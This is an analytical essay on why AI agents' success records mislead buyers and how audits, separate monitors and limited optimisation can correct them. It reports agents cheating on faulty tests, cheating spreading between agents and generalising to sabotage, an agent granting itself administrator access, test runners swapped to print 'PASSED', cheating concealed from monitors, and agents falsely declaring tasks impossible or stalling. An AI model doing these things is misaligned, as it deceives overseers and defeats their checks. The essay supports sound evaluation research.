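Cheating that is counted as a success can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026) studied this at Harvard Business School in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions prohibited.

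Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record. The record listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and marked it as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could reflect the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. A later experiment avoids this by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record:

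| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat greatly increased cheating in all three models, although the increase for GPT-5.6 Luna was much smaller than the one from 4% to 94%. Luna's starting rate was high, probably because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

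Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But it cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, so this result may not hold for other kinds of shortcuts. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

An accepted cheat could spread because other agents learn a method that works or because they infer that cheating is allowed. The evidence suggests that both matter. When agents working alone saw a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without it, so the method by itself had a modest effect. Permission had a clear effect, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even then, most agents copied a cheat that they knew an audit had rejected.

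This makes late corrections to a shared record less useful than they look. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. A corrected entry is as good as an accurate one for someone choosing an agent, but agents reading the record can still copy the cheat, so the company would do better to remove it than to relabel it.

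Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if the cheat wasn't already marked as accepted in the record. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do it, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after a second. When the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit doesn't always carry over to new work. It carried over more strongly when agents had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. Of those agents, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with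 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

All of these were programming tasks with one faulty test that was impossible to pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often a first cheat occurs in real teams. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) instead starts with agents that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Cheating spread from them to other agents, including from small models to stronger ones. On hard tasks, it sometimes intensified after the original cheating agent had left, because the code passed between agents had picked up more persuasive justifications for cheating.

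### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so whatever they picked up from the record lasted only while they could see it. Training can make the change permanent and affect more than tests. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding environments, which allowed such cheating. Around the time the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it started to do worse on all six of Anthropic's tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. These covered behaviour the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with people who had harmful aims.

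The experiment shows that a flaw in a coding score can damage behaviour unrelated to the score. The model had read about the hacks beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in research published in August 2026, found a similar spread from learned cheating to more serious misbehaviour.

One possible explanation is that training teaches a model to pay attention to the grader as well as the task. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly summary of research, describes an experiment that gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. The model's behaviour followed those beliefs more closely as reinforcement learning went on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted on a belief about their grader, in their case a false one.

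Anthropic also found that when it told the model in the training instructions that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. The permission seems to have stopped the model from learning that cheating meant breaking the rules, and so from breaking other rules too. However, the successes it earns by cheating still go into its record, and in Vaid's experiments permission made agents cheat more.

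## What happens when buyers award work by track record?

Suppose the company now gives most of its tasks each month to the agents with the highest success rates, either through contracts or through a router that picks an agent for each task. Raising an agent's score by a few points is then worth money to its vendor. The vendor can do this by making the agent more reliable, but it can also take easier tasks or press customers for lenient ratings. It can also use a good reputation to cheat a customer once for profit, or escape a bad one by restarting under a new name or version number.

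The best measurements of these responses come from human suppliers such as surgeons, freelancers and building contractors. The measurements show that these suppliers respond to the incentives, but the effects could be larger or smaller for AI agents.

### A case where the work improved

Acea, a utility that supplies power and water to the Rome area, began grading its contractors after fatal accidents at its electrical work sites. In October 2007, its engineers started checking sites against a fixed list of 136 safety and quality items. A few months later, Acea told contractors that the results would count for 25% of their score in future auctions and price for the rest. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues followed the audits for ten years in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023). Contractors met 25% of the standards before the first announcement, more than 80% before the first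 auction under the new rules, and about 90% from then on.

Results outside the record improved too, which suggests that contractors hadn't simply learned what auditors look for. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which it had left out of the scheme, got neither better nor worse. Contractors improved most on the items with the most weight in the score, as Wang and Huang's model of effort would predict, but they also improved on all the others. Andreyanov and colleagues put the benefits at €10 million to €12 million a year and found almost no extra cost to Acea. The contractors bore the cost, and their opposition eventually led Acea to drop the scoring auctions.

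Acea's engineers inspected the work, so the score didn't depend on a contractor's account or a customer's impression. The list also covered nearly everything Acea cared about. Few agents' logs have either advantage. Contractors who met only a quarter of the standards also probably had many easy improvements to make, while an agent that is already 90% reliable may not.

### Taking easier tasks

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But doctors know things about their patients that aren't in the data, so they can still choose patients who are healthier than their records suggest. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept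 only healthier candidates.

Dranove and colleagues tested this using records of older patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons have a lot of control over who gets one, but they can't choose who has a heart attack. If the report cards led surgeons to select healthier patients, bypass patients in the two states should have become healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients should not. Bypass patients' hospital use in the year before surgery, a sign of how ill they were, did fall by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, and there was no such fall among heart-attack patients.

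Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, so the published record would have looked like a success. But deaths among all heart-attack patients didn't fall and may have risen slightly. Patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year did clearly worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two points (the average rate for all heart-attack patients was about 9%), and their repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Doctors gave these sicker patients fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass surgery.

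Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues found a similar improvement when they also studied only those patients, which they attribute to the change in who had surgery. One benefit they found was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. Their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, too short a period to show whether weak surgeons later gave up the operation or others invested in better skills.

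An AI vendor could select tasks in the same way, even if the company adjusts for difficulty. Suppose the company labels some tasks "hard", and the vendor's agent would succeed on 70% of them. The vendor can tell that the agent would succeed on 85% of one half and 55% of the other. If it accepts only the first half, the agent's score on hard tasks will be 15 points too high. Vendors may be better at this than surgeons, because they can run a model that needs little compute on each request to predict whether the agent will succeed. Instead of openly refusing a task, the agent can keep asking questions, as Cursor's Composer did.

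But the company can also give every agent a copy of the same task, which no health department can do with surgeons, because a patient can't have the same operation from five of them. Dranove and colleagues suggest that reports on hospitals cover everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. If copies would cost too much, the company could do something similar for agents by dividing successes by the number of tasks offered, including those the vendor turned down.

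### Pressing for lenient ratings

A supplier scored by its customers can raise its score without doing better work. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online marketplace for freelance work such as programming and data entry. Over six years, the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

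To find out whether the work had improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text. When they applied the model to later reviews, the predicted ratings rose, but much less than the actual ones. They concluded that more than half of the increase in actual ratings came from employers lowering their standards. The true share is higher if the wording of reviews also became more generous.

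The marketplace had also asked employers for private ratings, which it showed to nobody else for ten months. The private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker at least four stars. When the marketplace began showing averages of the private ratings to other employers, the private ratings immediately started to rise, although the wording of the written reviews hardly changed.

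Workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given a private rating, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain why ratings rose. Some employers said they didn't want to harm the worker. Filippas and colleagues argue that this reluctance reinforces itself. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating seriously hurts a worker, so employers become less willing to give one.

Customers probably feel less guilty about giving a bad rating to software than to a person, so guilt may inflate AI agents' ratings less. But vendors can still push ratings up by offering discounts for reviews, or by asking for a rating only after a task has clearly gone well. An agent can also flatter its users, and the GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that training on users' ratings can encourage this.

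Ratings can also become less informative without rising. US federal agencies rate their contractors on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory". *CPARS Ratings and Trends* (HigherGov, 2023), an analysis by a firm that sells data on government contracts, found that fewer than 2% of contractors had received either of the two lowest ratings in any year since 2015. The two highest ratings also grew rarer for over a decade, until about 2021, by which time more than half of the ratings in many categories were "satisfactory".

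The effort of defending a rating may explain some of this bunching. Officials have to justify ratings in writing, and a contractor can challenge a bad one, in court if necessary. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) found that 200 of 238 defence contractor reports broke the rules, for example because the written account didn't justify the rating. The auditors didn't choose the reports at random, so the share for all reports could be different. An AI reviewer could justify any rating in writing with almost no effort, so effort is less likely to push agents' ratings towards the middle.

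### When a good reputation is worth betraying

Suppose a good record earns a vendor 100 more a month than a new one would, and the vendor values next month's money at 0.9 of this month's. Losing the record permanently then costs 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or 900. If the vendor can gain 1,500 by cheating once, the threat of losing its record isn't enough to stop it.

The vendor loses much less if it can restart under a new name and earn the full premium again after three months. Its loss is then 100 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 244. The table shows how the loss depends on the time needed to rebuild a record and on whether customers always notice the cheating.

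| Time to regain the premium | Loss if customers always notice | Expected loss if they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 244 | 122 |
| 6 months | 422 | 211 |
| 12 months | 646 | 323 |
| Never | 900 | 450 |

To deter a vendor from cheating for a gain of 500, the company would have to make every vendor with a new name, including honest newcomers, wait eight months for the full premium, even if it always noticed the cheating.

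Vendors that care more about the future have more to lose, but only if they can't restart easily. If a vendor values next month's money at 0.99 of this month's, losing the premium permanently costs it 9,900, eleven times as much as before, while losing it for three months costs 294. A large AI developer can hardly abandon its name, so its reputation gives it a strong reason to behave well, while an anonymous seller in an online marketplace may have almost no such reason.

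A vendor could betray buyers without stealing anything, by replacing the model behind a trusted name with a cheaper one and charging the old price until its scores reflect the change. Starting a new record for a new version may be honest, because the new version may really be a different agent. The company could attach the record to the vendor, but then a new version gets credit it hasn't earned. Attaching it to the version instead means that each release clears the vendor's past failures.

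### Agent markets without lasting identities

In some new marketplaces, an agent's owner can stay anonymous. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting entry in a public registry and lets customers attach feedback to it. The entry isn't tied to a known person or company, and the owner can abandon it and create another at little cost.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which buyers award work by track record. An agent's record consists of a score and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and improving either brings in more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly, earning a fee on the business it handles and choosing how much to spend on quality, or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it and carries on with a worse record. The model assumes that theft always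 damages the record and that customers react predictably. It leaves out fake ratings.

The main result is that a better reputation can make an agent more likely to cheat, because customers trust it with more money. Let *f* be the agent's fee as a share of the business it handles, *θ* the share it could steal, and *β* the value it places on next period's money relative to this period's. If records change very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

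*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*).

The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever. In one of Gatta and colleagues' examples, the fee is 6%, the agent could steal 70%, and *β* is 0.9. Honest work is worth 0.06/0.1, or 60% of the business handled per period, which is less than the 70% from stealing. An agent handling 1,000 per period would gain 100 more from stealing than from honest work, and one handling 10,000 would gain 1,000 more, before counting the cost of a restart and the income after it. At a *β* of 0.95, honest work is worth 120%, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive.

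A marketplace can reduce the temptation to cheat by requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 3% of the deposit's value per period, a deposit of more than about 14% of the business handled reverses the result in the first example, so that a better reputation favours honesty. But the deposit also makes honest work less profitable. Among agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never increases spending on quality and may reduce it.

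Gatta and colleagues also compare two outcomes for an agent that cheats. It either starts again with almost no record or keeps its identity with a lower score. Starting again generally deters cheating in more situations, because an agent that keeps its identity also keeps its long history. New names that are easy to get can still do harm, because although the marketplace's rules determine the outcome in the model, an agent free to choose would pick the one that hurt it less.

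These results come from theory and simulation, with no data from real agent markets. They also assume a decision-maker who cares about future income. For an AI agent, this is usually the owner, since the model doesn't keep the fees. The threat of losing business can stop an owner from planning a theft, but it doesn't stop an agent that cheats because of how it was trained.

### Routing by past success

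A router that always uses the agent with the best success rate adds only to that agent's record. Suppose a company's usual agent has done so many tasks that its success rate stays at 80%. A new agent is 90% reliable, and the company gives it ten trial tasks. The router then keeps using the new agent as long as its success rate is at least 80%.

The new agent has a 7% chance of succeeding on seven or fewer of its ten trial tasks and losing the work immediately. If it passes the trial, a later run of bad luck can still pull its score below 80%, which raises the total chance of losing the work to about 21%. The router then sends it no more tasks, so its score stays too low permanently, even though it is the better agent. With 50 trial tasks, the total chance falls to about 2%.

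Early good luck doesn't last the way early bad luck does, because a lucky agent keeps getting tasks and its score falls towards its true reliability. The scores of agents that a router has dropped therefore tend to be too low, while the winner's curse makes the top score in a one-off comparison too high. A vendor whose agent has been unlucky also has a good reason to restart it under a new name. A second trial would cut the chance of losing the work for good from 21% to about 4%, so a ban on new names would protect the company from cheats but also stop some unlucky agents from winning the work back.

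Routing can distort track records even when every agent gets plenty of tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 90% and 50%. A sensible router would send the hard tasks to A, where its advantage is larger, and the easy ones to B. A's recorded success rate would then be 75% and B's 90%. A buyer who compared only these overall success rates would replace A with B, even though A is better at both kinds of task.

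### Procurement rules and AI purchases

US law generally requires agencies to consider a contractor's past performance when they award negotiated contracts above a certain value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. The ratings cover matters such as quality, cost control and timeliness. They apply to the contractor, so a firm that supplies an AI service can change the model behind it and keep its record.

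There is much less evidence about how buyers use AI agents' scores. *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an article by a Microsoft developer advocate, argues that managers often require their teams to use the top model on a leaderboard without testing it on their own work. This is plausible, but the article has no purchase data. Neither it nor the studies of human suppliers can show how much extra business a higher score brings an AI vendor, how often vendors avoid hard tasks, or how often they change names to escape a bad record.

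The House and Senate drafts of the 2026 US defence policy bill would have replaced the subjective ratings in contractors' records with a list of negative events only, the news site ExecutiveGov reported. The final act left this change out, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

With a negative-only record, officials would not have to distinguish "satisfactory" from "very good", but suppliers would have more reason to restart under a new name. A new supplier's blank record would look the same as that of a supplier with ten years of excellent work. In the earlier example, the premium of 100 a month for a good record would disappear, and any supplier with a serious failure on file could regain a perfect record by changing its name. If buyers used such a record for AI agents, a developer might be able to clear an agent's record just by giving it a new version number.

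## How can a record stay informative while it is in use?

If the company awards work by track record, vendors will respond to whatever the record measures. The company can't prevent that, but it can collect some evidence that hasn't yet influenced anyone's choices. The simplest way is to choose an agent by its results on one set of tasks and then measure it on another.

### A second set of tasks for the winner

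Suppose again that all 20 agents are 90% reliable, so the best of them scores about 94% on 200 tasks. If the company runs that agent on 200 new tasks, its score will average 90%, because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over. A correction such as RULER's can only estimate that luck. The new score still has a standard error of 2.1 points, but the retest takes only 200 runs, compared with 4,000 for the first round.

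A company with no new tasks could split the logs, using 100 tasks to choose an agent and the other 100 to measure its reliability. Choosing on fewer tasks makes the choice slightly worse. If true reliabilities vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the winner on all 200 tasks is 92.6% reliable on average, compared with 92.1% for the winner on 100. Shrinkage avoids this loss by using all 200 tasks for both purposes, but unlike a separate measurement, it depends on a rough estimate of how much the agents differ.

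The second set loses its value if the company also uses it to choose an agent. Suppose the company requires 92% on the second set and works down its list until an agent reaches that score. About one agent in five will do so by luck, and the one that does will score about 93% on average, even though it is only 90% reliable.

A lower floor distorts scores much less. If the company rejects a winner only for scoring below 85%, an agent that is 90% reliable has about a 1% chance of being rejected, and one that is 80% reliable has about a 95% chance. The floor excludes good agents so rarely that it hardly changes their average scores. Vendors who see their second scores will also start adjusting to them, but the Ladder and the reusable holdout can slow this down.

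### Auditing finished work at random

If the company scores the second set with the same checks as the first, it will miss the same failures. To find them, it has to audit real work. If a share *f* of tasks fail, auditing *n* random tasks will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

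| Audits | Chance of finding a failure if the rate is 10% | If it is 2% | If it is 0.1% | 95% upper limit if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 95% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

Thirty audits will expose an agent that fails on a tenth of its tasks, but a clean result is weak evidence that the agent is really good.

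Audits are also better at limiting a failure rate than at ranking agents. Take the earlier pair, where A fails on 10% of tasks but its log shows 5%, and B fails on 12% but its log shows 3%. The company can audit tasks recorded as successes and estimate

true failure rate = recorded rate + (1 − recorded rate) × share of audited successes that were really failures.

With long logs and 150 audits of each agent, A will rank above B about three times in four. That is a big improvement on using the logs alone, which would almost always rank B first. But the company would need about 1,240 audits of each agent to separate the two by two standard errors.

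An audit has to go deeper than the routine check, or it will pass the same bad work again. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges that read only the record of an agent's actions with checks on what the agent had changed in a customer-service database. The false-pass rate was 17.3% for a generic judge and 11.5% for a judge with a rubric based on attempts with known outcomes, a difference of only three attempts. Either judge might do for routine scoring, but an auditor should look at the database.

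Auditors should also rerun software from a clean copy. *BenchMeUp* (2026) used agents to build test tasks and found that in 108 of 198 cases, a stage that had worked in the agent's own environment failed in a fresh one, usually because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. These failures were mostly accidents, but an agent can also cheat by changing its environment. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED".

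Even a deep audit misses some failures. If auditors recognise only 60% of the failures they look at, finding none in 150 tasks puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 3.3% instead of 2%.

The vendor must also be unable to predict which tasks the company will audit. Suppose auditors always pick the largest fifth of jobs, and the vendor uses a strong model that fails on 2% of those and a cheap one that fails on 12% of the rest. The audits will show a 2% failure rate, but the true rate is 10%. The company should draw its sample at random after the work is finished. It can still audit important jobs more often, as long as it gives each of those audited jobs less weight in the estimate.

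### Replacing test tasks

A hidden test needs new tasks to undo the effects of adaptive reuse. In the earlier example, a developer kept every useless change that happened to raise the score on 500 hidden tasks, and an agent that was 80% reliable ended up scoring about 87%. If the company replaces 100 of the tasks, the agent will score about 80% on the new ones and about 87% on the others. The seven-point gap directly estimates the overfitting, but its standard error is more than four points, so the company would need several replacements to be confident in the estimate.

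The comparison also assumes that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. The company can arrange this by writing a large pool of tasks at the start and assigning them to rounds at random. It then has to pay early for tasks it won't use for months, and some may be out of date by then.

Test tasks can become unreliable over time even if no developer trains on them. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, went through extensive human and automated review before release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found problems in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In about 12 of the 28, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In others, the tests required things that the instructions didn't mention.

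Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, so the old version was still useful. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained more than ten points and climbed three places on the repaired version, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Someone comparing an agent's old score with a rival's new one could easily have mistaken the effect of the repairs for a difference in ability.

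Repairing a test takes a lot of work and doesn't always restore its ability to rank the best agents. SWE-Bench Pro was designed to resist contamination through legal protections and restricted access to some of its data, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). After the audits that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on this. Whenever an engineer repaired a task, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the repaired version using only the new instructions.

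The revised test also blocked internet access. One leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. On the revised test, Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. On a harder subset, they solved 98.0% and 92.2%, but the subset has only 51 tasks, so the gap is three tasks. One of the audits looked for faulty tasks among those that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, which may have slightly favoured those models because faults that affected only other models were less likely to be found.

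Another option is to write new tasks and keep most of them secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 programming tasks that working engineers wrote for the benchmark, with unpublished solutions, and keeps 76 of the tasks secret. This prevents agents from finding the answers online, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds the tasks. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) objects that when a vendor builds a closed benchmark from its own usage data, nobody else can check whether the choice of tasks favours the vendor's agent. A buyer's own private test avoids this conflict of interest but is probably smaller.

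### Keeping one measure out of training

The company should also keep at least one measure that it does not use to train or choose agents. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, explains why with a model of an agent that can cheat openly or conceal its cheating. The agent gets no reward if a monitor detects either kind of cheating. If the monitor catches a share *d*ₒ of open cheating and *d*ₖ of concealed cheating, training favours concealment over open cheating whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than what the agent gives up to conceal its cheating, measured as a share of the reward.

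Suppose an agent cheats openly on 10% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, flagging 9% of all tasks. After training, the agent cheats just as often but conceals it, and the monitor catches only 30% of cases. The share of flagged tasks falls from 9% to 3%, which looks like a two-thirds reduction in cheating.

A second monitor, not used in training, might catch 90% of open cheating and 70% of concealed cheating. It would flag 9% of tasks before training and 7% afterwards. If cheating had really fallen by two-thirds and stayed open, both monitors would flag 3%, so the gap between their flag rates is a warning of concealed cheating. Hochberg calls this a divergence test. The test requires knowing that the two monitors are equally good at catching open cheating, and it fails if concealment works equally well against both.

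The second monitor stays useful only as long as vendors don't train against its findings and the company doesn't select agents by them. After that, it has the same weakness as the first monitor. The company therefore has to leave some known cheating out of training, at least for a while. It can partly make up for this by giving vendors the details of some cases and only the overall rate for the rest.

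### Optimising less

Instead of protecting the measure, a company can put less pressure on it. Stopping training early is one way to do that. Another is quantilisation, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed for choosing among possible actions:

1. Start from a trusted baseline, such as the way a careful person or an older, well-understood agent would behave.
2. Rank the possible actions by score, and keep the top fraction *q* of what the baseline would do.
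3. Choose among them at random, in proportion to how often the baseline would take each one.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer exactly. It divides the baseline probability of each action in the top-scoring fraction *q* by *q* and gives every other action zero probability, except for ties at the cut-off. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's, however misleading the score is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if you can't tell which apple is rotten.

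Gans's three-behaviour example shows how this works. The baseline is the agent before training, and the rare test-matching patches earn the highest reward.

| *q* | Careful | Quick | Test-matching | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

At *q* = 0.5 the agent is slightly more reliable than the best result of Gans's training at any strength (0.86). This is partly luck, because careful fixes happen to make up almost exactly half of the baseline in this example. A developer who couldn't see true reliability wouldn't know to stop at that value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how to set the threshold, including when an agent could adjust it from experience.

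The company could apply the same idea to its 20 agents by picking one at random from the top five (*q* = 0.25). Suppose one agent has a serious fault that is missing from its log. If the fault also inflates the agent's score, a company that always takes the top scorer might be certain to choose it. With a random pick from the top five, the chance is at most 20%. In the shrinkage example, picking this way lowers the chosen agent's average reliability from 92.6% to 91.7%.

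The loss is much larger when good options are rare. If the baseline produces an excellent solution once in a thousand attempts, an agent with *q* = 0.1 will produce one at most once in a hundred. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect limited optimisation of this kind to be cost-effective for advanced agents.

The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. An agent that quantilises separately at each of ten steps with *q* = 0.5 can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it is under the baseline. The baseline also has to be safe to begin with, and *Embedded Agency* treats this as an unsolved problem. If the baseline is an older agent that cheats on 4% of tasks, *q* = 0.1 allows cheating on up to 40%.

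### Rewarding accurate reports of broken tasks

Many of the worst cases of cheating began with tasks that had no honest solution. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access to the computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. The useful response would have been to report that the task was impossible.

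In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures. According to Hochberg, a model can also earn reward from OpenAI's new graders if it correctly reports that a task is broken, asks what an unclear task means, or stops without doing harm. The risk is that a model will report hard tasks as broken to avoid the work.

Hochberg's model can show how checking some of the reports affects this. Suppose completing a task earns 1, honest effort reduces the payoff by 0.2, and concealed cheating earns 0.6 on average after accounting for its downsides and the chance of being caught. Reporting that the task is impossible earns 0.7, or nothing if a check finds the report false. The table gives the expected payoff of each choice.

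| Chance that the task is impossible | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Report, none checked | Report, 19% checked | Report, 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without a reward for reports, the agent cheats in the last two rows. With a reward but no checks, it reports every task as impossible, including those it could probably have done. Checking 19% of reports fixes both problems, because the agent then works honestly in the first row and reports in the others.

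Checking half of the reports is worse. In the middle row, cheating again earns the most reward, because an agent that is unsure about a task risks losing its reward for an honest mistake. The best share to check depends on how much reward concealed cheating earns, which the company can't observe directly. The model also assumes that checks never make mistakes.

Experiments with simpler questions show that agents can learn to give up too easily. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (2026) notes that this threshold is one half for the common choice of λ = 1, however hard the questions are. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems with penalties of different sizes. At one penalty, the model declined to answer 11%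 of the problems it had often got wrong and 1% of the others. When the penalty was about three times as large, it declined even problems it had always solved.

A developer can discourage false reports by basing most of the reward on the reason the model gives. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model earns 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a second model confirms its explanation of what is wrong with the question. It loses reward for declining a question that has an answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead reduces the reward for declining when the model declines more often than expected across a batch of questions.

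Some programming tasks can be proved impossible automatically. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and tests into formal statements and tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. The proof depends on an accurate translation, and many real tasks are impossible for reasons outside the code, such as a missing password. The company can also test for false reports with pairs of tasks, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) does. The agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other, so an agent that always reports a problem will fail one of them.

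The record should also count accurate reports of impossible tasks separately. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, correctly reports 15 as impossible and fails on five. Counting the reports as failures gives a success rate of 80%, which penalizes the agent for honest reports. Leaving them out gives 94%, but an agent could then remove a hard task from the record by falsely reporting it as impossible. That would repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls. The company should publish all three counts and check some of the reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends scoring the accuracy of an agent's account separately from its work, but warns that training against an imperfect detector of false accounts may teach agents to evade it.

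### Tying the record to a version

An agent's record can become outdated within months. OpenAI estimated that its coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. The estimates varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users, so one overall figure would have been misleading even in October.

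Each entry in the record should identify the model version, the type of task, the surrounding software, the instructions, and the limits on time and computing. Time limits alone can change a comparison. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between two sets of surrounding software running the same model, GPT-5.4, but the gap closed when they allowed more time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends numbering versions of tasks, test environments and graders, so that people can trace a change in scores to its source.

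A company that starts a new record for every update throws away useful evidence, but one that keeps everything treats the new version as if it were the old one. A compromise is to count the old log as a smaller number of tasks. Let *p* be the agent's reliability, *N* the number of tasks in the old log and *s* the typical change in reliability from one version to the next (its standard deviation). If updates are as likely to help as to hurt, the old log is worth about

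*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *s*²)

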